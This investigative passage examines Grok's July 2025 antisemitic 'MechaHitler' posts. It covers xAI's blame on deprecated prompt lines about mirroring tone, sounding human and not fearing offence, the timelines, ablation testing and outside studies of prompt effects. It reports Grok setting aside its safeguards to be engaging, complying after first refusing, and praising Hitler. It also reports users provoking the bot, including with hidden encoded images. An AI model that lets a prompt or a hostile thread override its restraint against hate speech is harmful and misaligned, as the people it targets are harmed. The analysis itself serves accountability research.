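xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once. It disabled the bot at 3:13 PM Pacific, a little over 16 hours after the update. NPR saw the bot answer with images for a while after its text replies stopped, before those ended too. So xAI left the bot running for at least three hours after it knew that something was wrong. The round-the-clock team that it had promised in May had either missed the Polish posts overnight or was not yet in place. The reason that xAI gave for the shutdown was "increased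 abusive usage", which again put users at the centre of the story.

xAI also said that it first tests a new underlying model by itself, then connects it to the reply bot and tests the two together. The second stage includes attempts to provoke bad behaviour and trials of the bot's special prompt against the range of personas found on X. As described, this procedure starts when there is a new model. xAI did not say whether an update to the surrounding code had to pass the same tests, and the July update either skipped them or passed them.

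xAI also wrote that the root cause was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. The second claim is consistent with early reports that only the public bot had gone wrong, and Gold reported that people could still use the private tab while the public account was frozen. But this does not show how the same model would have behaved if the old lines had also reached the private tab.

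### The three lines that xAI blamed

xAI said that it had run ablations to find which lines did the damage, although it published no results. It called three of the eleven "operative". In Willison's excerpt they read as follows:

- On bluntness: "You tell it like it is", together with a statement that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- On matching the thread: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
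- On manner: "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", followed by an order not to repeat information that the post already contained.

xAI then listed three effects, which do not pair off neatly with the three lines. One was that Grok would set aside its "core values" in some circumstances to make an answer engaging, and so might give unethical or controversial opinions. This clearly belongs with the line about sounding human. Another was that Grok reinforced leanings that users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread. The last was that it gave priority to matching earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing. xAI ascribed this to an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, which is evidently a paraphrase of the line about tone, despite the quotation marks.

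xAI did not attribute a separate effect to the line about political correctness. Presumably it thought the line made the other two worse by removing a reason for Grok to hold back. The company did not blame the "maximally based" line or the one about distrusting the media, though most readers would readily suspect either one.

### How a hostile thread could carry into the reply

To illustrate the mechanism with a milder target, suppose someone posts a photograph of a caravan parked across two spaces. One person replies that caravan owners are all like this, another adds that they think they own the road, and a third tags @grok and asks, "thoughts?"

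Neutral instructions would most likely produce a dull answer, such as that the caravan may not fit into one space and that a single photograph doesn't prove anything about caravan owners in general.

With the old lines added, an answer that reflects the thread's tone will be scornful, because the thread is. The lines also rule out the dull answer, which is neither engaging nor much like what a person would write there. People who join such threads mostly pile on, so piling on is a probable continuation for a model trained on their posts. Since the bot must not repeat what the post contains, it has to add something, and the easiest addition in the same spirit is a fresh insult. The instruction to bring in related news might lead it to add a story about a caravan that blocked a mountain road. The prompt doesn't mention caravans, so the target comes from the thread, but the instructions lead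 the bot to treat that target with scorn.

Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread. When the next person tags the bot, the context includes one more scornful post, so the tone Grok mirrors is slightly harsher. There may also have been a wider feedback loop. The documentary's presenter suggests that if Grok was searching X while composing its answers, it could have found the viral screenshots of its own Hitler posts and imitated them. This is speculation, since xAI has not explained in detail how the bot gathers its material.

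This account explains several of the 8 July posts well. A question asked under Torba's post gave Grok an extremely hostile context. The account also explains the insults to Polish politicians, if users wrote to Grok in the abusive language they often use about politicians. An instruction to copy the user's tone would lead Grok to abuse Tusk in one thread and Morawiecki in another, whereas a model trained to favour one party would probably have insulted mainly that party's opponents.

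The explanation that Grok mirrored the thread works less well for its remark about the surname. In the accounts given by NPR and Maginative, a user asked who the woman in the screenshot was, and Grok added the remark about her name unprompted. Other people in the thread may already have made the same joke, in which case Grok was copying them. If nobody had, Grok supplied the bigotry itself in response to an angry conversation with a Jewish name in it. This is difficult to check because so many posts have been deleted. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by the toxic content, since companies first train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. He thought that the changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce such material.

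Even where Grok was clearly mirroring users, mirroring does not fully explain the posts. Most people told to match the mood of a conversation will join in its complaints but stop well before recommending Hitler, and developers train chatbots to stop too. xAI said Grok had core values that should have led it to answer responsibly or refuse, but that a request to be engaging was enough to override them. Stancil's case fits this description, because Grok refused at first and then complied. xAI meant its account to clear the underlying model, but in giving it admitted that the model's restraint was weak.

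### The announced fixes

xAI said that it had deleted the old instructions and "refactored the entire system". Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it is supposed to do, and the aim here was presumably to stop obsolete lines from slipping back in. The company then tested the whole bot again, using simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. It added systems for observing the bot in use and new checks before each release, without saying what these were. It also promised to publish the bot's new prompt on GitHub.

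The simulations, which ran the same threads through the repaired bot, are the most useful item here. They directly test whether that failure would happen again, but are a weaker test of whether the bot would go wrong on a new thread aimed at a different group.

None of these measures changes the trained model, which is consistent with xAI's diagnosis. However, the list does not include the training updates xAI had mentioned on 8 July.

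The new prompt kept some of the attitude of earlier ones. It still allowed politically incorrect claims, but only if they were "well substantiated with empirical evidence", and it told Grok to assume that media sources and X users were biased. It also told Grok not to engage directly with users who seemed to be manipulating or provoking it, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. This last instruction addresses Musk's complaint that Grok was too compliant. xAI had removed the line about politically incorrect claims on Tuesday, and bringing back a version of it implies that the company no longer blamed that line for the posts. The Decoder called the whole explanation a flimsy excuse and pointed out that xAI was still revealing very little about Grok's training data or alignment methods.

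A few hours after the bot came back, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and MechaHitler. He said he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This complicated xAI's explanation that the root cause was independent of the foundation model, which its statement called the underlying model. Musk promised that the next foundation model, V7, should be much better. Even so, Willison recorded that xAI was adjusting prompts again three days later, this time for Grok 4.

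Musk's post is about steering Grok's politics in general. He did not retract the company's account or say that bad training data had caused the posts of 8 July. The code update could have triggered the posts, and the training data could have been a source of Grok's disposition to write them. But anyone who read only the company's statement would have concluded that the model was fine, and Musk evidently did not think so.

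The members of Congress who wrote to Musk on 21 July asked what xAI did to keep antisemitic content out of its training sets, whether its tests had shown any sign of antisemitism before release, and which of the checks promised in May it had put in place. They also asked whether xAI had departed from its normal testing for the 4 July update, which Musk had advertised as a significant improvement. They set a deadline of 11 August for answers. They did not ask about the 7 July code update, which xAI had blamed for the posts since 12 July.

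## What the published prompts and the dates of the posts show

GitHub stores the earlier versions of a file with the time of each change, and posts on X have timestamps. Outsiders can therefore check part of xAI's July explanation by comparing xAI's changes with what Grok was posting before and after them.

### The order of events

News reports disagree about several dates, partly because of time zones. The Grok account posted its statement about banning hate speech at about 7 PM Eastern on Tuesday 8 July. Axios dates the statement to Tuesday evening, but *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok gets an update* (2025), an Associated Press story on Click2Houston, dates it to early Wednesday, which it already was in Europe. xAI launched Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July, California time, but Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* gives the date as Thursday.

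Sources also disagree about the day xAI changed the prompts. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reported that xAI edited the prompts in its public repository at 7:01 PM Eastern on Sunday 6 July, and WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) also gives Sunday. But *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, dated the change to Monday. The Verge's exact time makes Sunday more likely for the public copy. Hansen may have meant the day users noticed a difference, or a separate edit, since eWeek mentions several prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday.

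Axios dates Grok's remark about Jewish executives in Hollywood to Saturday 5 July, and Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) also puts an earlier reply in the thread on Saturday. WIRED says Sunday. The dates may differ because the conversation ran past midnight in some time zones.

The times of the code update and the shutdown come from xAI's statement, as reproduced on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*. The dates of the later prompts come from a New York Times analysis, as summarised in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

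| Date and time (Pacific) | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" | NPR |
| Sat 5 July | Grok writes that Jewish executives dominate the leadership of major Hollywood studios | Axios; Sunday in WIRED |
| Sun 6 July, 4:01 PM | xAI adds lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims to the prompt on GitHub | The Verge; Monday according to Hansen |
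| Mon 7 July, about 11 PM | A code update starts adding the deprecated instructions | xAI |
| Tue 8 July, morning | Grok makes its remark about the surname Steinberg | WIRED, for the day |
| Tue 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables the reply bot | xAI |
| Tue 8 July, hour unknown | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from GitHub | NPR |
| Wed 9 July, late | xAI launches Grok 4 | Willison |
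| Fri 11 July | xAI gives the reply bot a new prompt and, late that night, apologises | The Decoder; Engadget |
| Tue 15 July | xAI brings back a prompt that allows "politically incorrect" claims | The Decoder |

### The timing of the worst posts

xAI said that the faulty update was active for 16 hours. From 11 PM on Monday to 3:13 PM on Tuesday is 16 hours and 13 minutes, but since both times come from the company, this shows only that its figures agree with each other.

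The Polish posts are better evidence because they turned obscene on the morning the update went live. The Steinberg reply came about nine hours after the update. Grok was still replying in text at around 6 PM Eastern, shortly before the time xAI gives for the shutdown. The praise of Hitler and the "MechaHitler" posts date from the same Tuesday.

The main rival explanation is Sunday's prompt edit about media bias and politically incorrect claims. If the live prompt changed at the same time as the public copy, Grok had been using these lines for 31 hours when the code update arrived. The worst posts that journalists collected all came after the update. This supports xAI's explanation, because the published lines do not seem to have been enough on their own to produce such posts, at least in the conversations people were having with Grok that weekend.

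Sunday's lines could still have contributed to the bad replies. xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect sometime on Tuesday, so Grok's prompt probably contained both Sunday's lines and the old ones for much or all of the 16 hours. xAI did not say whether its ablations included removing only Sunday's lines. If xAI ran that test and the bad replies continued, that would have been good evidence that the permission was harmless.

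The timing of Tuesday's posts makes a slow, general drift in Grok's behaviour an unlikely explanation for them, and so does the private app's reported good behaviour. The dates do not show whether the cause was the code update or something else that xAI might have done to the reply bot that night.

### Grok's answers before the code update

The Hollywood conversation began with a viral post saying that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". A user asked Grok, "once I know what?" In the thread as Mowshowitz reproduces it, Grok answered with a list that included "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity". Another user then asked whether a particular group was putting these themes into films. Grok said yes and named Jewish executives at Warner Bros, Paramount and Disney.

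The question about a particular group was likely to prompt an antisemitic answer, unlike the earlier question. The post above the earlier question was the kind of hint people use when they have a conspiracy in mind. Grok responded with political grievances when it could have said that the post was too vague to interpret.

eWeek reports that a month earlier, in June, Grok had written that several factors shape media content, "not just leaders' religion", and that claims of Jewish control are antisemitic. The two answers could differ by chance or because of how users phrased their questions, but people were noticing a wider change that weekend. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

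Replying to complaints about the Democrats answer, an X user called Grace pointed out that the published prompts had not changed, and suspected that the cause was the system that fetches sources for Grok. If Grace had checked the current version of the prompts, the Democrats answer also came before Sunday's edit. Fetching different sources could change Grok's politics without any new instruction, and Mowshowitz thought that Grok might simply have relied on one partisan source. xAI could also have changed the live prompt without publishing the change, or switched the bot to a retrained model. In his announcement on 4 July, Musk did not say what the company had improved.

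The old instructions cannot explain the earlier answers unless xAI misdated the code update. xAI did not claim that they could, since its statement was about "what happened on July 8th". The earlier answers were also much milder. Mowshowitz observed that someone determined to defend the Hollywood reply could say that Grok was only reporting what critics believed. That defence does not work for its praise of Hitler. The most natural reading is that something had biased Grok by 5 July and that a second change, the only one xAI explained, made it much worse on the night of the 7th.

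Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council told followers on X that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new, according to Axios. This is weaker evidence of an older problem than it looks, because the phrase is also an ordinary English expression and Axios does not say how many of those posts were about Jewish surnames or how many came from that Tuesday. Reichlin-Melnick himself blamed the prompts that Musk had "put in a few days ago" for turning Grok into "an antisemitism machine".

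Wyatt Walls, the X user who had exposed Grok's prompt in February, said that Sunday's edit went well beyond the widely quoted line about political correctness. According to Walls, it also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. That may also have mattered, because xAI later said that the fault of 7 July left Grok too susceptible to what X users had written. If Walls was right, xAI had deliberately removed some of Grok's protection against such posts a day and a half earlier, and its statement did not mention this.

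### The gap between the published and live prompts

xAI had started publishing its prompts in May, after the South Africa episode. That was unusual at the time: The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* named only xAI and Anthropic as doing so among the major companies it checked. But people who consulted the repository on 8 July were not seeing everything that the bot was reading.

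If xAI's later account is right, Willison blamed the wrong lines. On 10 July, his best guess was that the lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims were the root of the problem. Two days later, he added a note that xAI had blamed different instructions, which were not in the published prompts.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) criticised xAI for updating the repository by hand and suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. This would prevent some discrepancies, but perhaps not the one in July. According to xAI, other code added the old lines to the instructions, so an accurate automatic copy of the prompt file could still have left them out. To show the full instructions Grok received, xAI would have to publish them after its software had assembled them.

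The absence of the line about not being afraid to offend from the May prompt doesn't prove that xAI was hiding anything. The reply bot had been on X since early March, and xAI published no prompts until the middle of May, so the company may have removed the line in between. The sentences about being "extremely skeptical", which were in both the May prompt and the July additions, could then have been left over from the older version. This would fit xAI's description of the instructions as deprecated. It would also mean that nobody outside the company can confirm when xAI last intended Grok to use them.

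Users sometimes try to check a live prompt by asking the chatbot to print it. Babuschkin defended letting users do this in a February post that has since disappeared. On 12 July Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, was refusing such requests. Another user then showed that the text might only be failing to display, so the report may not mean that xAI had become less open.

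It is also unclear exactly when the permission to be politically incorrect came back. The New York Times dated its return to 15 July, but a few days earlier The Decoder's report on the apology had already described a similar permission, with a demand for empirical evidence. The confusion probably arises partly because there was more than one prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found that Grok 4's prompt had kept the line after xAI removed it for Grok 3. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also found it among Grok 4's instructions after the edits of 15 July. The reply bot therefore lacked the permission for a week at most, and Grok 4 may never have lost it.

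By 13 July, xAI had added a note to the repository about Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI called this "not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". It was therefore using a prompt to restrain a fault that it traced to the underlying model, only a day or so after saying that the model was not to blame for a different fault, the Hitler posts. In the 15 July version, xAI told Grok to reach its own conclusions and not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". The mention of past Grok would make sense if xAI had seen the bot's old posts coming back through search.

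### Posts that Grok started

Musk blamed people for manipulating Grok, and xAI attributed the outputs to Grok's tendency to echo users. According to KnowTechie, the historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had started some of the hateful exchanges without provocation.

The Steinberg reply is a good test of this. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* reconstructs the thread, which began with a TikTok screenshot of a woman reacting to a comment that women in the military were useful only for sex. Another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" Grok replied with its remark about Steinberg's surname, ending "Every damn time, as they say."

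The bigotry in that screenshot was aimed at women. A bot that copied the posts around it might have insulted female soldiers, but nothing in the part of the thread that Mediaite describes would have led it to bring up Jewish surnames.

However, Grok must have found the Steinberg account outside its training data, because the account had attracted attention only a few days earlier, for its comments on floods. The most likely source is X, which Grok could search. Many users there were furious with the account, and some may have been making the same joke about the name. The words "as they say" in Grok's post would be consistent with a phrase borrowed from them.

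xAI's explanation can stretch to cover this. Its summary said that the fault made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", which would include posts that it found by searching. Its more detailed list of effects mentions only posts in the same thread. On the broader version, Johnston could be right that the user did nothing to provoke Grok, and xAI could be right that Grok was repeating what others had written. But xAI has not published what the search returned, so outsiders cannot tell whether Grok borrowed the remark or supplied it.

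The mirroring explanation fits the posts that followed better, because by then the thread whose tone Grok was supposed to match included its own first reply. When a user asked what Grok was implying, it called the pattern an "empirical observation", and in another post it listed Shapiro, Goldstein and Cohen as similar names.

Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok also began bringing up Steinberg unprompted in other posts, including the one in which it recommended Hitler. Grok may have mentioned Steinberg unprompted in that post, but Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes the post as an answer to someone who had asked what could be done about "anti-white racism".

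Johnston's objection therefore weakens Musk's explanation more than xAI's, because asking who a woman in a picture is does not amount to manipulation. The objection does leave a gap in xAI's account of where the remark about the surname came from, which the company could probably fill from its own logs.

### Deleted posts and hidden context

xAI deleted several posts on the Tuesday, including the one that named Steinberg, according to CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*. There were good reasons to take them down. But without the originals, outsiders often have only a screenshot of the reply, with no way to see the rest of the thread or establish the exact time. Even the Steinberg exchange, among the best documented, has a disputed start: Mediaite puts it on Tuesday morning and Blue Square Alliance on Tuesday night.

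A complete thread might not be enough either. Mowshowitz describes Grok tagging Pliny the Liberator, a user known for getting around chatbots' restrictions, in an unrelated conversation. Someone had posted an image with a message encoded in it, apparently using a tool that Pliny had written, and readers could not see the message. Nobody has shown that hidden text like this prompted Grok's best-known replies.

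Users were also trying to get Grok to produce offensive posts. Blue Square Alliance describes people phrasing questions so that Grok would endorse Holocaust denial, sometimes to see how far it would go and sometimes to get a post worth sharing. Once the first screenshots had spread, far more people had a reason to try. The large number of offensive posts from Tuesday afternoon may therefore exaggerate how quickly Grok itself was getting worse. This matters less for the Polish insults and the Steinberg reply, because they appeared before most people knew that anything was wrong.

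### Whether Grok 4 was already on X

PolitiFact and most other accounts attribute the posts to Grok 3. Talia Ringer and Walls both suspected that xAI had already switched the reply bot to Grok 4, but Walls had a more specific reason. Early in the episode, the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. After Grok 4 launched, users found that it often searched for Musk's views when asked for its own. According to Read, Walls suggested that the two behaviours came from the same model.

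If Walls and Ringer were right, much of xAI's defence would be in doubt, because its claim about the underlying model and the comparison with the private app both depend on the bot not having a new model.

But the resemblance is weak evidence. Something in the thread or a search result could have led Grok 3 to write as Musk, and writing as the wrong speaker is different from looking up Musk's opinions.

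The dates also show that a switch to Grok 4 could explain only part of what happened. A switch by 4 July might explain the Hollywood replies that weekend, but not the later sudden change in Grok's Polish answers. A switch on Monday night would explain that change, but would have come too late to explain the weekend replies. xAI could settle when it switched models by publishing a record of which model the reply bot used each day.

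## Tests that change the prompt and keep the model the same

Grok's worst posts followed the code update of 7 July, but the timing alone does not establish which words in its instructions caused them. Testing that requires running the same model on the same threads with different instructions. xAI said it had done this within days. The New York Times later ran a similar test with the prompts xAI had published, and academics have measured how much prompts change other models' outputs.

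### xAI's ablations

To ablate the July prompt, an engineer could take a thread that led to a hateful reply, restore everything Grok had read at that moment, and run the model many times with all eleven deprecated instructions in place. The engineer would then delete one instruction, repeat the runs, and compare how often Grok gives hateful replies. If they become much rarer without the line about matching the thread's tone, that line was contributing to them.

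xAI named its three "operative" lines but gave no figures. The passage that Engadget and Willison quoted does not say how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without them, how many times xAI ran each version, which threads and which version of the model it used, or what it counted as a bad reply. This is normal for the industry. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, note that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their prompts do.

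The missing rates matter because instructions can work together. Suppose that matching a hostile tone causes harm only when the prompt also tells Grok not to be afraid to offend. Deleting either line would then fix the problem, and an engineer could blame either one. Deleting the eleven lines one at a time takes eleven comparisons, but testing every combination takes 2,048 versions of the prompt. xAI did not say whether any of its three lines was enough to cause the problem by itself.

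The number of runs matters too. If Grok gave no hateful replies in 500 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, or 30 hateful replies in 5,000 similar requests.

With the figures, readers could check more than which lines of the prompt xAI blamed. The most useful figure would be how often Grok produced antisemitic posts in the same threads without any of the old instructions. If that rate was close to zero, xAI's account of the trigger would be hard to dispute. If Grok still praised Hitler in one thread out of fifty, the code update had made an existing problem worse. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) shows what such reporting could look like. It describes a method for finding the parts of a prompt that drive biased output and gives rates for its examples, such as a prompt that led two open models to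 write right-leaning text 80% of the time.

xAI's result has some credibility even without numbers, because only xAI had the logs, the model and the full prompt. It also blamed an instruction about tone, whereas a company inventing a test result would probably have picked a more obvious cause, such as the "maximally based" line. But xAI had a strong interest in finding a cause that it could delete from the prompt.

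However good the ablations were, they could not support the statement's claim that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". They changed the prompt and kept the model the same, so they could show how different prompts affected that model's outputs, but not how much the model itself mattered. xAI may have meant only that nobody had changed the model that night, which is a narrower claim and could well be true.

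### The New York Times test

The most informative outside test appeared at the start of September 2025 in the New York Times story "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image". New England Public Media (2025) describes it as a study of thousands of Grok's answers.

The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They put the questions to Grok through its API, a paid service that lets programmers send the model text along with their own system prompt. According to The Decoder, they recreated the reply bot's older behaviour by using the system prompts xAI had given it at different times.

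When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok said with the 16 May prompt that it could not answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, which permitted politically incorrect claims, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Grok also said that there were "potentially infinite" genders with the 8 July prompt, but with the 11 July prompt it said that there were only two and dismissed the earlier idea as "subjective fluff".

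FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. These figures do not measure how far the answers moved.

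heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers had been growing more conservative since May, but that the first update after the Hitler posts moved them significantly to the left. xAI reversed this within days. In that first update, xAI presumably deleted the line that permitted Grok to be politically incorrect. If so, the Times came close to testing the effect of removing that line alone, although xAI may have changed other lines at the same time.

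If the API served the same model throughout, only the prompts can explain these shifts. The test therefore supports the general idea behind xAI's explanations, which is that a developer can noticeably change Grok's political answers within hours without retraining it. It also suggests that the published permission affected Grok's politics. xAI could still be right to leave that permission out of the operative lines, because a sentence can shift a model's answers about taxes without making it praise Hitler.

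The reporters also tested what The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that lacks xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test by a company that sells tools for checking AI models, found Grok further right than most rivals but still left of centre. It also found Grok the most contrarian of the models and the most likely to take extreme positions. So the trained model does not seem to have been far-right by default. But a model that gives moderate answers to a survey can still produce neo-Nazi content when it is given a neo-Nazi thread to reply to.

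The answers that moved left suggest that changing a prompt does not shift a model's politics predictably. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok was "not that easy to control", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). One likely reason is that xAI's instructions were vague. "Politically incorrect" does not specify a position on abortion, so the model's training shapes which position it infers.

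The Times asked Grok 41 survey questions and did not recreate the conditions of the reply bot. The questions came without a thread, an angry crowd or a search of X, and xAI had never published the July additions as part of its prompt. The Decoder nevertheless attributes the Hitler posts to the instruction to be politically incorrect, which the 41 questions do not test.

### Attempts to repeat the July conditions

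Nobody appears to have published a faithful re-run of the July set-up. That would require the version of Grok 3 the bot was using, its full prompt including the old lines, the original threads and the results of Grok's searches. After 12 July, anyone could have approximated the set-up fairly well by adding the old lines to a published prompt and writing some hostile threads, but this is no longer possible with the original model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that Grok 3 can no longer be queried, and relies on conversations saved in February 2026 to compare it with a later version.

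Researchers have come closer to testing whether outsiders could at least detect a change of prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a method that works from answers alone:

1. Ask a model the same open-ended questions many times on two occasions.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists for each occasion.
3. Measure how similar the two averages are.
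4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two occasions many times, and measure the similarity after each shuffle.

If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages as far apart as the real ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In an experiment with Grok 4 and its published prompt, the method flagged all 37 pairs of answer sets in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it had not.

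Someone who sampled the reply bot every day in July 2025 might have had good evidence of a change on the night of the 7th. But the method relies on the model staying the same. A new model could also shift the answers, and an auditor could not tell from the test whether the prompt or the model had changed.

Some academic papers cite Grok as an example of how much a prompt can affect a model's output. Neumann and colleagues do this, but they attribute the July posts to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for the May incident. Such citations repeat xAI's account, so they should not count as further evidence for it.

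### How far prompts move other models

Explicit instructions can greatly change a model's political answers. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec et al., 2026) tested seven models, including Grok 4.3, with system prompts describing twelve political characters, from moderate to hardline. Each prompt was 70 to 250 words long and addressed the model directly ("You believe..."). Each model answered 70 questions ten times for each character and ten times with no character, for a total of 63,700 answers.

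The choice of character explained about 88% of the variation in answers to economic questions and 93% for social questions. The choice of model explained less than 3% of either. Differences in how models reacted to the same character explained a further 8% and 5%, respectively.

These percentages depend on what the researchers chose to vary, so they don't settle the argument in xAI's favour. Twelve characters picked to cover the political spectrum are bound to produce large differences. Bućan and colleagues point to an earlier audit that kept the character fixed and varied the wording of the questions. In that audit, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation. Both results can be right, because the share of variation due to the prompt depends on which prompts and models are compared.

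Less forceful prompts can have much less effect. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) told models to act as, for example, a political consultant on the left or right, then asked them yes-or-no questions. Most of the models barely changed their answers, even when the system prompt also spelled out positions on nine topics. The main exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and one small Google model. Answers shifted more when the researchers put a few politically slanted questions and answers into the user's message, which is a little closer to Grok's situation in a thread full of other people's opinions.

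The two papers used different models and prompts, so they do not necessarily conflict. Model size may partly explain their differing results. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) both found that larger models generally followed political characters more closely, and many of the models that Bianchi and colleagues tested were small.

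A prompt can also improve one aspect of a model's behavior while worsening another. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the instructions on political even-handedness that its developer, Anthropic, uses on its website, and scored how consistently the model treated matching requests from opposite political sides. With the instructions, consistency of tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but consistency of helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the overall score hardly changed.

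Political opinions are an imperfect stand-in for hate speech, which developers train models to refuse. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) measured toxic language directly, comparing models' output with and without an assigned character. Telling Alibaba's Qwen to be "hateful" raised its typical toxicity score about ninefold in one set-up, and a "nasty" character raised DeepSeek's more than tenfold. The effect varied between models, and frequent refusals limited it. These prompts explicitly called for nastiness, whereas the July instructions told Grok to be blunt and engaging, and any nastiness came from the thread it was replying to.

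### Whether other models would have done the same

Mowshowitz was sure that the published prompt line would not have caused such outputs in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. His default guess was instead that fine-tuning was the cause, with the prompt changes "helping things along".

Mowshowitz made his prediction about the one-sentence prompt on 9 July, three days before xAI disclosed the longer set of instructions, and his comparison with other models is hard to apply to that set. Eleven lines that tell a model to mirror a thread, sound human and not fear giving offence push it much harder than one sentence about well-substantiated claims. Mowshowitz's experience with other chatbots is still some reason to expect that they would have resisted the longer set.

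Mowshowitz also quoted roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who argued that it is hard to prompt a model out of its deeply ingrained worldview and "taboos". The taboo against praising Hitler is about as strong as any that developers train into chatbots. If roon is right, the fact that a prompt overcame it so easily suggests that it was weaker in Grok than it should have been. The experiments with hateful characters make this less certain, because prompts did overcome some models' restraint in them.

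Post-training affects how a model responds to hostile text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) gave the same harmful language to base models, which have only been pretrained, and to versions of those models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The base models tended to respond with harmful language too, in some cases with a probability above 98%. The further-trained versions did so much less often, but did not stop entirely.

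Commercial chatbots also differ in how much their answers shift with the user's opinion. In July 2026, Timoneda had scripted users tell six AI systems whether they liked pineapple on pizza and then ask for the system's own view, scored from 0 to 10. With each step from dislike to neutral to liking, Grok 4.3's answer moved by 4.34 points on average, the most of the six, while Claude's moved by 1.88. Yet when users expressed sympathy for Nazism, Grok condemned it as firmly as the other systems did. Grok 4.3 is newer than Grok 3 and ran without the July 2025 instructions, so this result is weak evidence of how firm Grok 3 would have been.

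### How the prompt and the model can both be necessary

The invented numbers below illustrate the disagreement. In this example, two companies each test a model on the same 1,000 hostile threads, once with an ordinary prompt and once with the old July instructions added.

| Invented number of hateful replies per 1,000 threads | Ordinary prompt | Old instructions added |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, with weak training against hate speech | 1 | 80 |
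| Model B, with strong training against hate speech | 1 | 2 |

Model A's developer deletes the instructions, sees hateful replies fall from 80 to 1, and correctly concludes that the prompt caused the problem. A critic gives the instructions to both models, gets 80 hateful replies from A and 2 from B, and concludes, also correctly, that A's training caused the problem.

Most of A's 80 hateful replies needed both the instructions and the weak training, so dividing the blame between the two does not help. Deleting the instructions would prevent 79 of the replies, and training A as well as B was trained would prevent 78. Those numbers add up to 157, nearly twice the number of replies, because either change alone would prevent most of them.

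Other invented results would support different conclusions. If Model B had also produced 75 hateful replies with the instructions, the prompt would have been enough to make even a well-trained model write them, and Mowshowitz's objection would fail. If Model A had produced 60 with its ordinary prompt, the instructions would have been a minor factor and xAI's explanation would be badly misleading.

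xAI's ablations, if it ran them as described, give the company real figures for Grok's row. For the other row, somebody would have to run the old instructions and the original threads through a rival's model. The instructions are public. xAI said that it used the threads to test its repairs, so it presumably had copies, but it has not released them.

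## What is known about how Grok was trained

If a rival's model would have resisted the old July instructions better than Grok did, the difference would come mostly from training. xAI has published very little about how it trained Grok 3, the model behind the reply bot in both episodes. Outsiders have to rely on xAI's internal instructions to the people who rated Grok's answers, a series of Musk's posts, an odd habit of Grok 4 that matches no known instruction in its prompt, and the safety reports that xAI began publishing after the July scandal.

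### Instructions to the annotators

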